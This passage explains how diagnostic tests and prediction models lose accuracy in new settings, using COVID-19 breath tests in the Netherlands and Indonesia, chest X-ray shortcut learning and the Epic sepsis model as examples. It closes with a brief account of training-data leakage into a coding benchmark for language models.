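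Part of the difference comes from how long researchers waited for diagnoses. Of the 79 referred patients whose positive results at first seemed false, 28 had a cancer recorded in the registry within two years. So did 113 of the 5,014 people whose negative results had seemed correct. Counting these cancers raises the PPV but lowers the sensitivity from 66% to 53%. Many of the later cancers in the negative group were probably unrelated to the original symptoms, so the 53% figure may understate the test's sensitivity.

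### Deriving the positive predictive value

The 99.6% in the table's first row would mislead anyone considering screening, because 69% of the people in that study had cancer. To see how the PPV depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease, take N people and a prevalence of π. The test correctly flags N × π × sensitivity people and wrongly flags N × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives

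PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

The formula is easier to use with odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor on the right, called the positive likelihood ratio, describes how much a positive result multiplies the odds of disease.

Purnamasidhi, Darwinata and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of AI-powered GeNose C19 to Diagnose Volatile Organic Compounds*, tested the Indonesian COVID-19 breath test on 118 adults at a university hospital in Bali. The device flagged 54 of the 65 people with a positive PCR test and gave a negative result for 39 of the other 53, so sensitivity was 83.1%, specificity 73.6% and PPV 79.4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.831 / 0.264 ≈ 3.15, and a PPV of 79.4% corresponds to odds of 3.86. The odds of infection before the test were therefore 3.86 / 3.15 ≈ 1.23, a prevalence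 of 55%. A reader can use the same calculation to find the prevalence in any paper that reports sensitivity, specificity and PPV but omits prevalence.

The next table applies the Bali sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at several prevalences.

| Prevalence | Infected people flagged | Uninfected people flagged | PPV | Share of negative results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 458 | 119 | 79% | 78% |
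| 10% | 83 | 238 | 26% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 8 | 262 | 3% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 264 | 0.3% | 99.98% |

If 1% of 1,000 travellers were infected, the device would flag about 270 people, of whom only about 8 would have the virus. Specificity would have to be about 99.2% for half of the positive results to be correct. Negative results would be correct 99.8% of the time, but 99% of these travellers were uninfected to begin with.

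The PPV in a paper often reflects the ratio of cases to controls that the researchers recruited. Chen and colleagues report a PPV of 0.85 for detecting pneumonia in ventilated patients, from a study with 33 cases and 26 controls. With the same sensitivity (0.79) and specificity (0.83), the PPV would be about 0.34 on a ward where 10% of ventilated patients had pneumonia.

### The people tested in Bali

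The participants came for voluntary PCR testing between March and October 2023. Their typical age was 23, only one smoked and three had symptoms. The study is therefore weak evidence about older people, smokers or people with a cough from another cause. Purnamasidhi and colleagues found no personal characteristic that significantly affected accuracy, but with so few smokers and people with symptoms, they were unlikely to detect such an effect.

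An infection rate of 55% is surprisingly high for volunteers who almost all felt well, and the article doesn't explain it. If the hospital had invited people who already knew they were infected, for example, infected and uninfected volunteers might have given their breath samples at different times or in different places.

The article also gives no confidence intervals, but from its counts they are about 72% to 90% for sensitivity and 60% to 84% for specificity. Purnamasidhi and colleagues compare their results with the laboratory study's headline figures, which include the training data. If the comparison uses only that study's test samples, the fall in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the fall in specificity probably isn't.

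Purnamasidhi and colleagues conclude that the device may be useful for cost-effective screening, but at a prevalence of 1%, even the most favourable specificity in the interval would give a PPV of only about 5%.

### Why a cut-off does not transfer

The error rates at a cut-off depend on how scores are distributed among people with and without the disease, and both distributions can change with the patients. The original cut-off may also have performed well partly by chance. Rutjes and colleagues found that studies that chose the cut-off after seeing the results had diagnostic odds ratios 1.3 times as high as those that fixed it beforehand, although the confidence interval (0.8 to 1.9) is compatible with no difference.

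Even if the error rates stay the same, a new clinic may need a different cut-off because the disease is rarer there. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis, recommends weighing true against false positives separately for settings with high and low prevalence. Suppose a strict cut-off gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and a lenient one gives 90% and 75%. Among 1,000 people with a prevalence of 30%, the lenient cut-off finds 60 more cases and causes 140 more false alarms, or about 2 for each extra case. At a prevalence of 1%, it finds 2 more cases and causes 198 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra case.

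The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a doctor should order the scan when the chance of cancer exceeds 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. To use this rule, the doctor needs a calibrated model, which a high AUC does not guarantee. If a model is calibrated, about 10% of the people it assigns a 10% risk have cancer.

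### Recalibrating a model

When only the prevalence has changed, developers can correct the predictions without new training:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

Suppose half the people in the training data had cancer, so the odds were 1, and a clinic uses the model where 2% do. A predicted risk of 80% has odds of 4. The corrected odds are 4 × (0.02 / 0.98) / 1 ≈ 0.082, a risk of about 7.5%, which is below the 10% threshold for a scan. A person would need an uncorrected prediction of about 84% to reach that threshold. A clinic that applied it to the uncorrected predictions would order far too many scans.

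Patients at the new clinic usually differ in other ways too. Developers then use the results of local patients with known diagnoses to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*:

log(new odds) = *a* + *b* × log(old odds).

Changing *a* moves all the predictions up or down. A *b* below 1 makes them less extreme, which is often necessary after overfitting or when the new patients are harder to tell apart. In the earlier example of advanced and early cancers, if half the people in both settings have cancer, the right values are *a* = 0 and *b* = 1/3. A person with a score of 2.5 then has a 73% chance of cancer instead of the 95% the original model would give.

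Recalibration with a positive *b* does not change how the model ranks patients, so the AUC in that example stays at 0.76. The doctor gets more accurate probabilities, but the model separates the groups no better. Estimating *a* and *b* also requires many local patients when a disease is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, a clinic would have to follow 1,000 people to get about 20 cases.

### Screening, triage and ruling out

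A test's intended use determines which errors matter most. Screening looks for disease in people without symptoms, nearly all of whom are healthy, so specificity has to be very high. In the English trial, about one person in 100 had a positive Galleri result, and about half of these had cancer. The test detected only about a third of cancers, so for every 1,000 people screened it found roughly 5 cancers, missed 10 and gave 5 false alarms. GeNose detected a much larger share of infections in Bali, but at a prevalence of 1% its PPV would be far lower because it would give about 260 false alarms per 1,000 people.

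Even an accurate screening test may not help anyone, because finding a cancer earlier doesn't always change what happens to the patient. The NHS-Galleri trial therefore randomly assigned its 142,000 volunteers to have the test or not. According to the trial's website, the group that had the test had more cancers diagnosed at stages 1 and 2 and fewer at stage 4. But the number of stage 3 and 4 cancers combined, the trial's main measure, did not differ between the groups. Researchers are still studying whether the test reduces deaths from cancer.

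Accuracy results for a screening test can be encouraging without showing whether screening reduces late-stage cancers. *European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) congress 2025*, a conference report, gives interim results from another study of Galleri, in which 61.6% of positive results were correct. Everyone in that study got the test, so there was no randomly chosen untested group with which to compare the number of late-stage cancers.

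A triage test helps decide which patients to investigate first. *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) announces a trial of several blood tests for this purpose in more than 20,000 people aged 45 and over who see a family doctor in England about abdominal symptoms. Only 2–6% of urgent cancer referrals currently lead to a cancer diagnosis. The trial will assess how well the tests work alongside doctors' judgement, which is more useful than measuring accuracy alone because a test that flags only the patients a doctor would have referred anyway adds nothing.

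Ruling out a disease requires high sensitivity, because a patient with a false negative result may go home without further tests. Of the referred patients with a negative Galleri result, 97.6% had no cancer in the hospital records, compared with 93.3% of all the patients. The negative result lowered the chance of cancer from 6.7% to 2.4%. The study's researchers judged this reduction too small to justify ending investigations, except in patients with suspected cancers of the upper digestive tract.

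Jackson and colleagues estimate that Galleri could have made diagnosis more efficient for 101 of 533 cancers and delayed it for 49. The 49 include only cases where a positive result pointed to the wrong part of the body, so they leave out any delays from false reassurance. Both figures are hypothetical, because the researchers worked them out afterwards from the records. GRAIL helped fund the work and employs three of its authors.

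SpiroNose's lung-cancer result in patients with COPD shows how a test's value for ruling out disease depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Only 72% of its negative results were correct, but 84% of the people tested had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 99.6% would be correct in a group where 5% had cancer. That calculation assumes the device would detect tumours in such a group as reliably as in people already referred to a hospital, whose tumours may be larger.

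## Two COVID-19 breath tests put into public use in 2021

In 2021 two governments let people rely on a COVID-19 breath test instead of a swab. The Netherlands' public testing sites used the SpiroNose, the device whose results on lung cancer and lung scarring held up in new patients. Indonesia used GeNose C19 at railway stations and airports. By the end of the year, the Dutch had abandoned their test and Indonesia had dropped GeNose from its travel rules. The Dutch case is much better documented because the health ministry later released internal emails, memos and letters under the country's open-government law.

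### What Dutch officials knew when they ordered

Breathomix offered the SpiroNose as a way to rule out infection. A visitor to a testing site breathed into it for under a minute and could leave if the result was negative. Everyone else, about 30% of visitors, still needed a PCR or similar test. An infected person with a negative breath result therefore went home without a second test.

The evidence came from 4,510 people who gave both a breath sample and a swab at public testing sites. De Vries, Vigeveno and colleagues trained a model on 904 of them, chose a cut-off, and applied the model and cut-off to three further groups (*Ruling out SARS-CoV-2 infection using exhaled breath analysis by electronic nose*, 2021).

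| Group | People | Infected | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 904 | 35 | 0.947 | – | – |
| Validation | 904 | 33 | 0.957 | 100% | 78% |
| Replication | 1,948 | about 250* | 0.937 | over 99% | 84% |
| People without symptoms | 754 | about 50* | 0.909 | 98% | 82% |

*An asterisk marks an estimate from the sensitivity and the one infected person missed in each of these groups.*

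The Outbreak Management Team (OMT), a specialist panel that advises the Dutch government, considered these figures on 11 January 2021 and advised that testing sites could use the device for screening. RIVM's *Advies n.a.v. 125e OMT* (2021), a later letter from the national public health institute, says that the OMT also wanted officials to monitor the test carefully once it was in use. The panel had also noticed that, oddly, the breath patterns bore no relation to the amount of virus that the PCR test found. The health inspectorate then granted the company a temporary exemption from the usual European authorisation procedure, according to a May 2021 news article in *Science*.

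The ministry had already ordered 500 devices in October 2020, three months before the OMT's advice, and it ordered another 1,300 on 19 January 2021, ten days before Amsterdam first used the test on the public. *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Van Haga and Kuipers, 2022), a record of parliamentary questions and the health minister's answers, gives the official position that nobody doubted the test's performance at the time, given the validation data.

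Outside experts were also impressed. Patrick Bossuyt, an Amsterdam researcher who specialises in evaluating medical tests, told *Science* that the results were "quite stunning". But he and others could not read the study until the team posted it online on 16 February, more than two weeks after the launch.

Few of the people who had checked the test earlier were independent of it. Two of the study's authors received fees from Breathomix, and a third was the company's scientific adviser. LCT's *Landelijk Expertteam Spironose Ademtest* (2021), a government planning document, describes Amsterdam's health service as leading both the validation and the roll-out. Mariken van der Lubben, who worked for the health service and co-wrote the study, told Reuters in *Dutch to roll out rapid breath tests for COVID-19* (2021) that a negative result was "a very reliable outcome and you can go".

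### What 33 out of 33 can show

The validation group's sensitivity of 100% rests on 33 infected people. If the true sensitivity is *p*, the chance of finding all 33 is *p*³³. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which that chance is 2.5%:

*p* = 0.025^(1/33) ≈ 0.894.

A test that misses one infected person in ten could therefore have produced this perfect score.

The replication group was much more informative. The model missed one of about 250 infected people, a sensitivity of 99.6% (interval 98% to 100%), so a small sample can't explain what happened later. The model separated infected from uninfected people very well in Amsterdam, with the study's devices and visitors.

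Results from the participant groups could not show how well the test would work elsewhere. De Vries and colleagues describe the replication and symptom-free groups as external validation, but RIVM describes the whole evaluation as research at one location in Amsterdam. Healthcare in Europe's *SpiroNose*, a March 2021 interview with Rianne de Vries, mentions two testing sites, both in studies run with the same health service. The evaluation was closer to a temporal validation than to a test in a new place.

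### Twenty-five people cleared

In mid-February Amsterdam's health service stopped using the test because some people it had cleared turned out to have COVID-19. *Science* reported 25 such cases, including a law professor who tweeted that she was in hospital within days. De Vries, the company's chief operating officer, was surprised by the halt. In DutchNews.nl's *Coronavirus breath testing stopped after several false negatives*, she suggested that staff might have used the device wrongly, for example with a slow internet connection or after cleaning it with alcohol.

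About a week later the ministry, the inspectorate, the health service and the company agreed that the device had not failed. They attributed most of the cases to user error. In the rest, two or more days had passed between the breath test and the PCR test, long enough for someone to become positive.

*Ademtesten Analyse Venray & Amsterdam* (2021), an email sent on 12 February by a consultant whose job was to support the roll-out and Breathomix, lists the individual cases. Venray, a town in the south-east, had submitted 14 and Amsterdam 11. These total 25, so they are probably the cases that *Science* counted.

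Eight of the 11 people in Amsterdam had taken their PCR test on a different day. One of the other three breath samples had the disturbed curve that alcohol in the air can cause. For another, the software had returned "indeterminate", but staff had recorded "negative". The third test was missing from the logs. The consultant therefore counted no false negatives in Amsterdam. In Venray the causes included unstable air, a filter fitted halfway through a measurement and visitors who stopped breathing out too soon. An internet failure on 5 February spoiled a measurement of the room air, which invalidated every test after it. Three of the 14 cases remained unexplained.

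*Amsterdam to restart using 'very reliable' coronavirus breath tests* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) reports that the health service said workers had misread the results. The consultant's list supports this explanation for only one of the 11 Amsterdam cases.

The consultant was right to set aside the eight cases with PCR tests on other days, because they are weak evidence either way. The spoiled measurements are different, because people still went home with a negative result. Software that clears a visitor after an internet failure has a design fault, even if staff should have noticed the failure. The consultant proposed automatic warnings, but advised using them cautiously because they would make the test less useful. The review looked for mistakes only in tests with a disputed result. Staff probably made some of the same mistakes in tests that gave the right result, and a fair estimate of accuracy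 would have to exclude those tests too.

### Misses per test and misses per infected person

*Inzet Ademtesten door GGD* (2021), a memo on the roll-out, calculated on 24 February that only 0.2% of cases were false negatives. It compared the resulting "99.8%" with the 98% reliability that the OMT wanted, and concluded that the test was doing better than required.

The 0.2% appears to be a share of all tests, whereas sensitivity is a share of infected people. The two are linked by

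misses per test = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity).

Missing infections in 0.2% of all tests would mean a sensitivity of 95% if 4% of visitors were infected, as in the training group, and 80% if 1% were. Even these figures are too favourable, because people with a negative breath result normally had no PCR test, so many missed infections would never have been found.

A commercial testing company, Lead Healthcare, kept using the SpiroNose while the health service held back. It screened workers at a company in the port of Rotterdam and people preparing the Eurovision Song Contest, and had done more than 30,000 tests by May. De Vries told *Science* that the false negative rate was about 0.1%. If that was again a share of all tests, the SpiroNose missed about 30 infected people. Its sensitivity would then have been 90% if 300 of the people tested were infected, and 70% if 100 were.

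Kuipers later denied that the Eurovision and port testing had been a success. The only reason he gave was the February halt at the public testing sites, so his denial is no stronger as evidence than the company's 0.1% figure.

### Checking every result at three sites

The government set up an expert panel, the Landelijk Expertteam Ademtest, to advise on restarting. In March the panel recommended giving every visitor both a breath test and a PCR test until at least 100 people had tested positive by PCR, and repeating this at a second location because results in Venray and Amsterdam had been so different. To pass this strict check, the breath test could miss at most four of the 100. A device with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass only about 2% of the time, one with 95% would fail more often than not, and one with 97% would pass about 82% of the time.

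The panel told the project team that matching the study's sensitivity in everyday use was neither realistic nor necessary. It still set the minimum at 90%, higher than the 80% that the Netherlands accepted for antigen tests. One reason was that people the breath test did not clear would take a second test, which could also miss the infection. The other was that the SpiroNose's results had not been linked to the amount of virus. Antigen tests mostly miss people with little virus, but the SpiroNose might miss highly infectious people just as often as those with little virus.

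In the February email, the consultant had objected to a plan for two weeks of parallel PCR testing at each new site, calling it a kind of pseudo-scientific revalidation and an unacceptable business risk for Breathomix. De Vries took a different position in public, telling Healthcare in Europe that it was important to keep checking some negative results by PCR.

The checks took place in Venray, Apeldoorn and Amsterdam. In April the health services still planned to use the devices at about 65 locations before the end of June. By July most of the 1,800 devices were in storage, according to Skipr, a Dutch healthcare news site, which cited the newspaper *de Volkskrant*.

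According to RIVM's letter of 6 September, sensitivity at the three sites ranged from 67% to 86%, and specificity from 19% to 36%. Clearing a quarter of visitors at random would give a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 25%, near the middle of both ranges. The OMT advised against further use, and the government ended the contract.

### Why the SpiroNose failed

User error had seemed a reasonable explanation in February, but the three-site check made it much less convincing. Staff had new training and better-prepared rooms, and the parties discussed problems and solutions every day. In its letter of 5 July, *Reactie op Conclusies verdiepende analyse* (2021), the Landelijk Expertteam Ademtest reported no clear sign that fixing human or environmental factors had helped. Results were also similar at all three sites, which would be surprising if each had its own operating problems.

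Another possible explanation is that the researchers in the original study left out breath curves that the software rejected. According to minutes of the steering group for rapid tests (Stuurgroep sneltesten en innovatie, 2021), one person was convinced that they had, and that this explained much of the difference. A member of the expert panel who had worked on the study repeatedly denied it. The disagreement kept the panel from producing a further report.

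Leaving out bad curves could have inflated the study's specificity, but only a very large number of them would explain the result. Suppose the test still cleared 82% of uninfected people with good curves and nobody with bad ones. For specificity to drop to 36%, as it did at the best site, only 0.36 / 0.82 ≈ 44% of uninfected visitors could have given good curves. More than half would have given an unusable sample, and at the worst site more than three quarters.

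The virus had also changed. Springer Nature Communities' *Breath-based COVID tests impacted by emerging variants* describes another breath test that became less accurate at detecting infected people when the Omicron variant replaced Delta. A new variant could also have lowered the SpiroNose's sensitivity, but not its specificity, which is measured in uninfected people. A different cut-off would not have restored the SpiroNose's accuracy either, because sensitivity and specificity both fell.

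The model is therefore the most likely source of the problem. It may have relied on something specific to the study's sites, season or visitors, or it may not have worked on the newly built devices. The published figures are not enough to tell which. Running the study's original devices next to the new ones at one site would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

Breathomix objected to parts of the analysis in an email on 1 July. The expert panel acknowledged the email but left it out of its advice. A member of parliament later cited the inspectorate's view that the company had too little chance to comment on the reports. Kuipers replied that this view concerned one incident, and that Breathomix had always been able to examine the results. He also wrote that the company had repeatedly refused to share all its test data, so he could not give the total number of tests or false negatives.

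The ministry's order for 1,300 devices was a mistake separate from any flaws in the model. The OMT had asked for monitoring because it did not know how the test would perform in practice, but the ministry placed the order before any monitoring had begun. A GGD planning slide shows that the health service's project group wanted a small practical trial to find problems before a large roll-out. The trial could have been short. In late August 2021, about 11.5% of tests at public sites were positive, and at that rate roughly 870 visitors would include 100 infected people. Even at the training group's rate of 4%, 2,500 visitors would have been enough.

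The state had paid about €25 million by February 2022, and Breathomix was suing for roughly €25 million more. The study's results are still on the company's website. Breathomix's *Ruling out SARS-CoV-2 infection using exhaled breath analysis by electronic nose* cites the version posted in February 2021 rather than a journal article. It reports its sensitivity of 98–100% but omits the later results from the three sites.

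### GeNose C19 in Indonesia

Indonesia approved its breath test on less published evidence. The health ministry gave GeNose C19 a distribution permit in December 2020, and in early 2021 the national COVID-19 task force accepted it for long-distance train passengers on Java. Researchers at UGM, a university in Yogyakarta, invented the device, and the university announced its first use at the city's Tugu station. By April 2021, 44 stations and 21 airports were using the test, and about 500,000 train passengers had taken it. Independent validations were still at an early stage then, and the developers' laboratory study of 83 people did not appear in a journal until August 2022.

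A station is a difficult place to use this device. Nurputra and colleagues warn that perfume, hand sanitiser, cleaning products, car exhaust and some foods can disturb its readings, as can large changes in temperature or humidity. Operators have to prepare the room and the machine, and the people they test have to fast beforehand.

The task force stopped accepting GeNose for travel when emergency restrictions began on Java and Bali on 3 July 2021. Djawanews reported the change in an article about accusations that the device's inaccuracy had contributed to a surge in cases. Its inventors rejected the accusations. It is unclear whether the accusations prompted the decision or the task force was tightening travel rules generally.

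The GeNose team responded in VOI's *UGM Research Team Confirms GeNose C19 Distribution Permit Is Still Valid*. Its spokesperson, Mohamad Saifudin Hakim, said offices, campuses and Islamic boarding schools were still using the device. He put its accuracy at 93–94% and said external validation was still under way, seven months after the permit. It is unclear whether the university ever published that validation. The later test in Bali came from another university.

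Hakim also cited results from the stations, where about 9% of travellers without symptoms had tested positive, which he considered close to the national rate of 14%. But false alarms alone could produce nearly the same figure. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%, both within the range of the laboratory results, the device would flag 9% of travellers if only 1.2% were infected. About 79 of every 90 people flagged would be uninfected.

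With the false-alarm rate found in Bali, the device would have flagged at least 26% of travellers rather than 9%, even if none were infected. So the version used for travel probably raised fewer false alarms than the one in Bali, although it could have done so by missing more infections.

Hakim described the break from transport as a chance to train the model on new variants, and said the device had to stay in real use to become smarter. Each retraining produces a new model, so an accuracy measured on one version may not apply to the next. Further use also provides little information about a model's mistakes unless people take a PCR test as well. Without PCR results for the travellers, nobody can tell whether GeNose failed at the stations, or whether any failure came from the model or the operators. The approval is easier to fault, because the task force let travellers rely on the test before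 anyone had finished an external validation.

### The InspectIR breathalyser in the United States

In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a third breath test, the InspectIR COVID-19 Breathalyzer, for emergency use. The machine is about the size of carry-on luggage and uses GC-MS to look for five compounds. FDA's *Test provides results in less than three minutes* reports a study of 2,409 people with and without symptoms, in which sensitivity was 91.2% and specificity 99.3%. A follow-up study found similar sensitivity for the Omicron variant.

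The FDA calculated that if 4.2% of people were infected, 99.6% of negative results would be correct. By the same method, about 85% of positive results would be correct. If the infection rate in the study was also 4.2%, about 101 participants had the virus, and the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 84% to 96%. The Dutch study tested its model on more than 300 infected people and reported a higher sensitivity, so the American evidence on missed infections was, if anything, weaker.

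The FDA was more cautious about how results could be used. A trained operator had to run the test under the supervision of a licensed health care provider, and a positive result needed confirmation by a molecular test such as PCR. A negative result did not rule out infection, and doctors were not to base treatment or isolation decisions on it alone. InspectIR Systems' *Fact Sheet for Patients* (2022) warns that infected people without symptoms may not exhale enough of the compounds to test positive. At a Dutch testing site, such a person could have gone home after a negative breath test without a further check.

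## The same failures in imaging, hospital software and language models

Overfitting, leakage, confounding and changes in patient mix can affect any model that learns from examples. Researchers have found these problems in medical imaging and hospital software as well as in breath tests, although X-ray models aren't affected by gas-sensor drift or room air. Leakage has also undermined a leading test of language models.

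### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. When they divided the NIH and Mount Sinai images into training and test sets, they kept each patient's images together. For pneumonia detection, they used the Indiana images only for testing.

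| Training data | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 (0.64–0.81) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 (0.67–0.84) |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 (0.75–0.89) |

*Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. A dash marks a combination left out here.*

The model trained on both hospitals had a misleadingly high AUC of 0.931 on their combined patients. Its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. In Indiana its AUC was 0.815, so it did about as well there as at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

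That figure is so high because pneumonia was far more common at one hospital. It appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. A model that recognised the hospital and nothing else would have an AUC of about

(1 + 0.91 − 0.20) / 2 ≈ 0.86,

and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they tried this.

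The published figures also give a rough idea of what the trained model was doing. A random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, comes from different hospitals about 75% of the time. To reach 0.931 overall, the model must have ranked about 98% of these mixed pairs correctly, compared with 79% of pairs from a single hospital. Sorting by hospital alone would also rank about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly.

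Neural networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One that the team trained for this purpose identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images, partly from details such as the labels that mark a patient's left or right side.

The team then assembled several cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each, an experiment most breath studies could not run. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the model performed consistently in Indiana. When it was about ten times as common at one as at the other, the AUC rose on those hospitals' patients but not in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of confounding than a comparison between studies, because the researchers changed the confounder themselves.

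The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The performance of the models trained at a single hospital did not fall significantly in Indiana, but the confidence intervals allow a fall of 0.1 or more. The labels also differed. People read the Indiana radiology reports to decide which patients had pneumonia, while software did this for nearly all the other images.

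### COVID-19 models that used shortcuts

During the pandemic, some developers took X-rays of infected people from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another. A model that can identify the collection as reliably as the network above could reach an AUC above 0.999 from that alone.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined models of this kind with techniques that show what drives a prediction. The models relied on confounders, such as markings on the image and the patient's position, and failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues add that even an external test may miss a shortcut, as happened with the cough model. If hospitals everywhere X-ray very ill patients in bed and everyone else standing up, a model that detects position will do well at all of them.

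Researchers can instead look for shortcuts in the data before building a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each test for one shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate infected from uninfected people, the shortcut is present. Sharpness and contrast both predicted COVID-19 in COVIDx, a public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Like the room-air check for breath tests, this method finds only the shortcuts that researchers think to test for.

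A systematic review by Roberts and colleagues (2021) concluded that none of the COVID-19 imaging models it covered was fit for clinical use. According to *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, the reviewers' reasons included insufficient validation and datasets that were too small or too mixed. The breath studies had much the same faults. Hospitals have taken chest X-rays for over a century, and doctors already know that they show lung disease, but this useful signal did not stop the models from learning something else.

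*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) treats shortcut learning as a general problem in imaging, not limited to COVID-19 or to one type of network. It adds that more data does not necessarily help, but better-annotated and less biased data can.

Changing the data can also make a task harder for legitimate reasons. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* reports that networks that did well on a public set of children's X-rays did worse on images from a second hospital. The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, fell by up to 0.19. The article calls the earlier performance "spurious". However, the second hospital diagnosed the type of pneumonia using tests for the microbe as well as X-rays and symptoms, so different labels may explain part of the fall.

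Some imaging models keep their accuracy. The model in *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* had an AUC of 0.995 in the first cohort and 0.984 in a second. It only distinguished pneumonia from normal X-rays, and the same shortcut could have worked in both cohorts. Still, the fall of about 0.01 is far smaller than the losses in most of the breath tests that failed.

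### Software that predicts sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study at the University of Michigan's hospitals found only 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

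The Michigan study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

Part of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. These orders partly record the diagnosis, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

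In a later comparison, the Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests.

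In 2022, Epic released a revised model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
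| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median length of stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The new model did better than the old one at all four systems, where the old model's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model's results also agree reasonably well with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But all four systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how well it works without that step.

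The hospitals also could not have shared a cut-off. Scores run from 0 to 100, and Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37 instead of its own 14.

The figures in the table also leave out some of the patients who became ill fastest. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. They made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases and none of these, its sensitivity for all cases is 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%.

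False alarms remain common too. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

The alerts were in use, so they may also have influenced the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the effect was limited because sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already used the old model's alerts.

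Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from doctors. They trained the revised model on about 250,000 visits and stays in a Massachusetts hospital group, then ran it on 198,494 later ones. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.89 with the definition of sepsis used in training, 0.94 with a definition based on a US quality measure and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. Two studies of a medical model can therefore report AUCs that differ by 0.09 just because they define the disease differently.

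Dutta and colleagues also report results by patient group, which show a strong spectrum effect. About 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Much of the model's overall AUC comes from separating seriously ill people from those who soon went home, which doctors can often do without software. This may also help explain the high AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median visit lasted about five hours.

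An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the company already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally. But Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Coding questions that models had already seen

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, to compare language models. For coding, the best known was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from an older benchmark. In each task, the model receives a bug report from a public software project and the code from before the repair. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works.

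Because the projects are public, their repaired code is on the internet, where AI companies collect training data. A model's training set may therefore include the test answers, which is the simplest form of leakage. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

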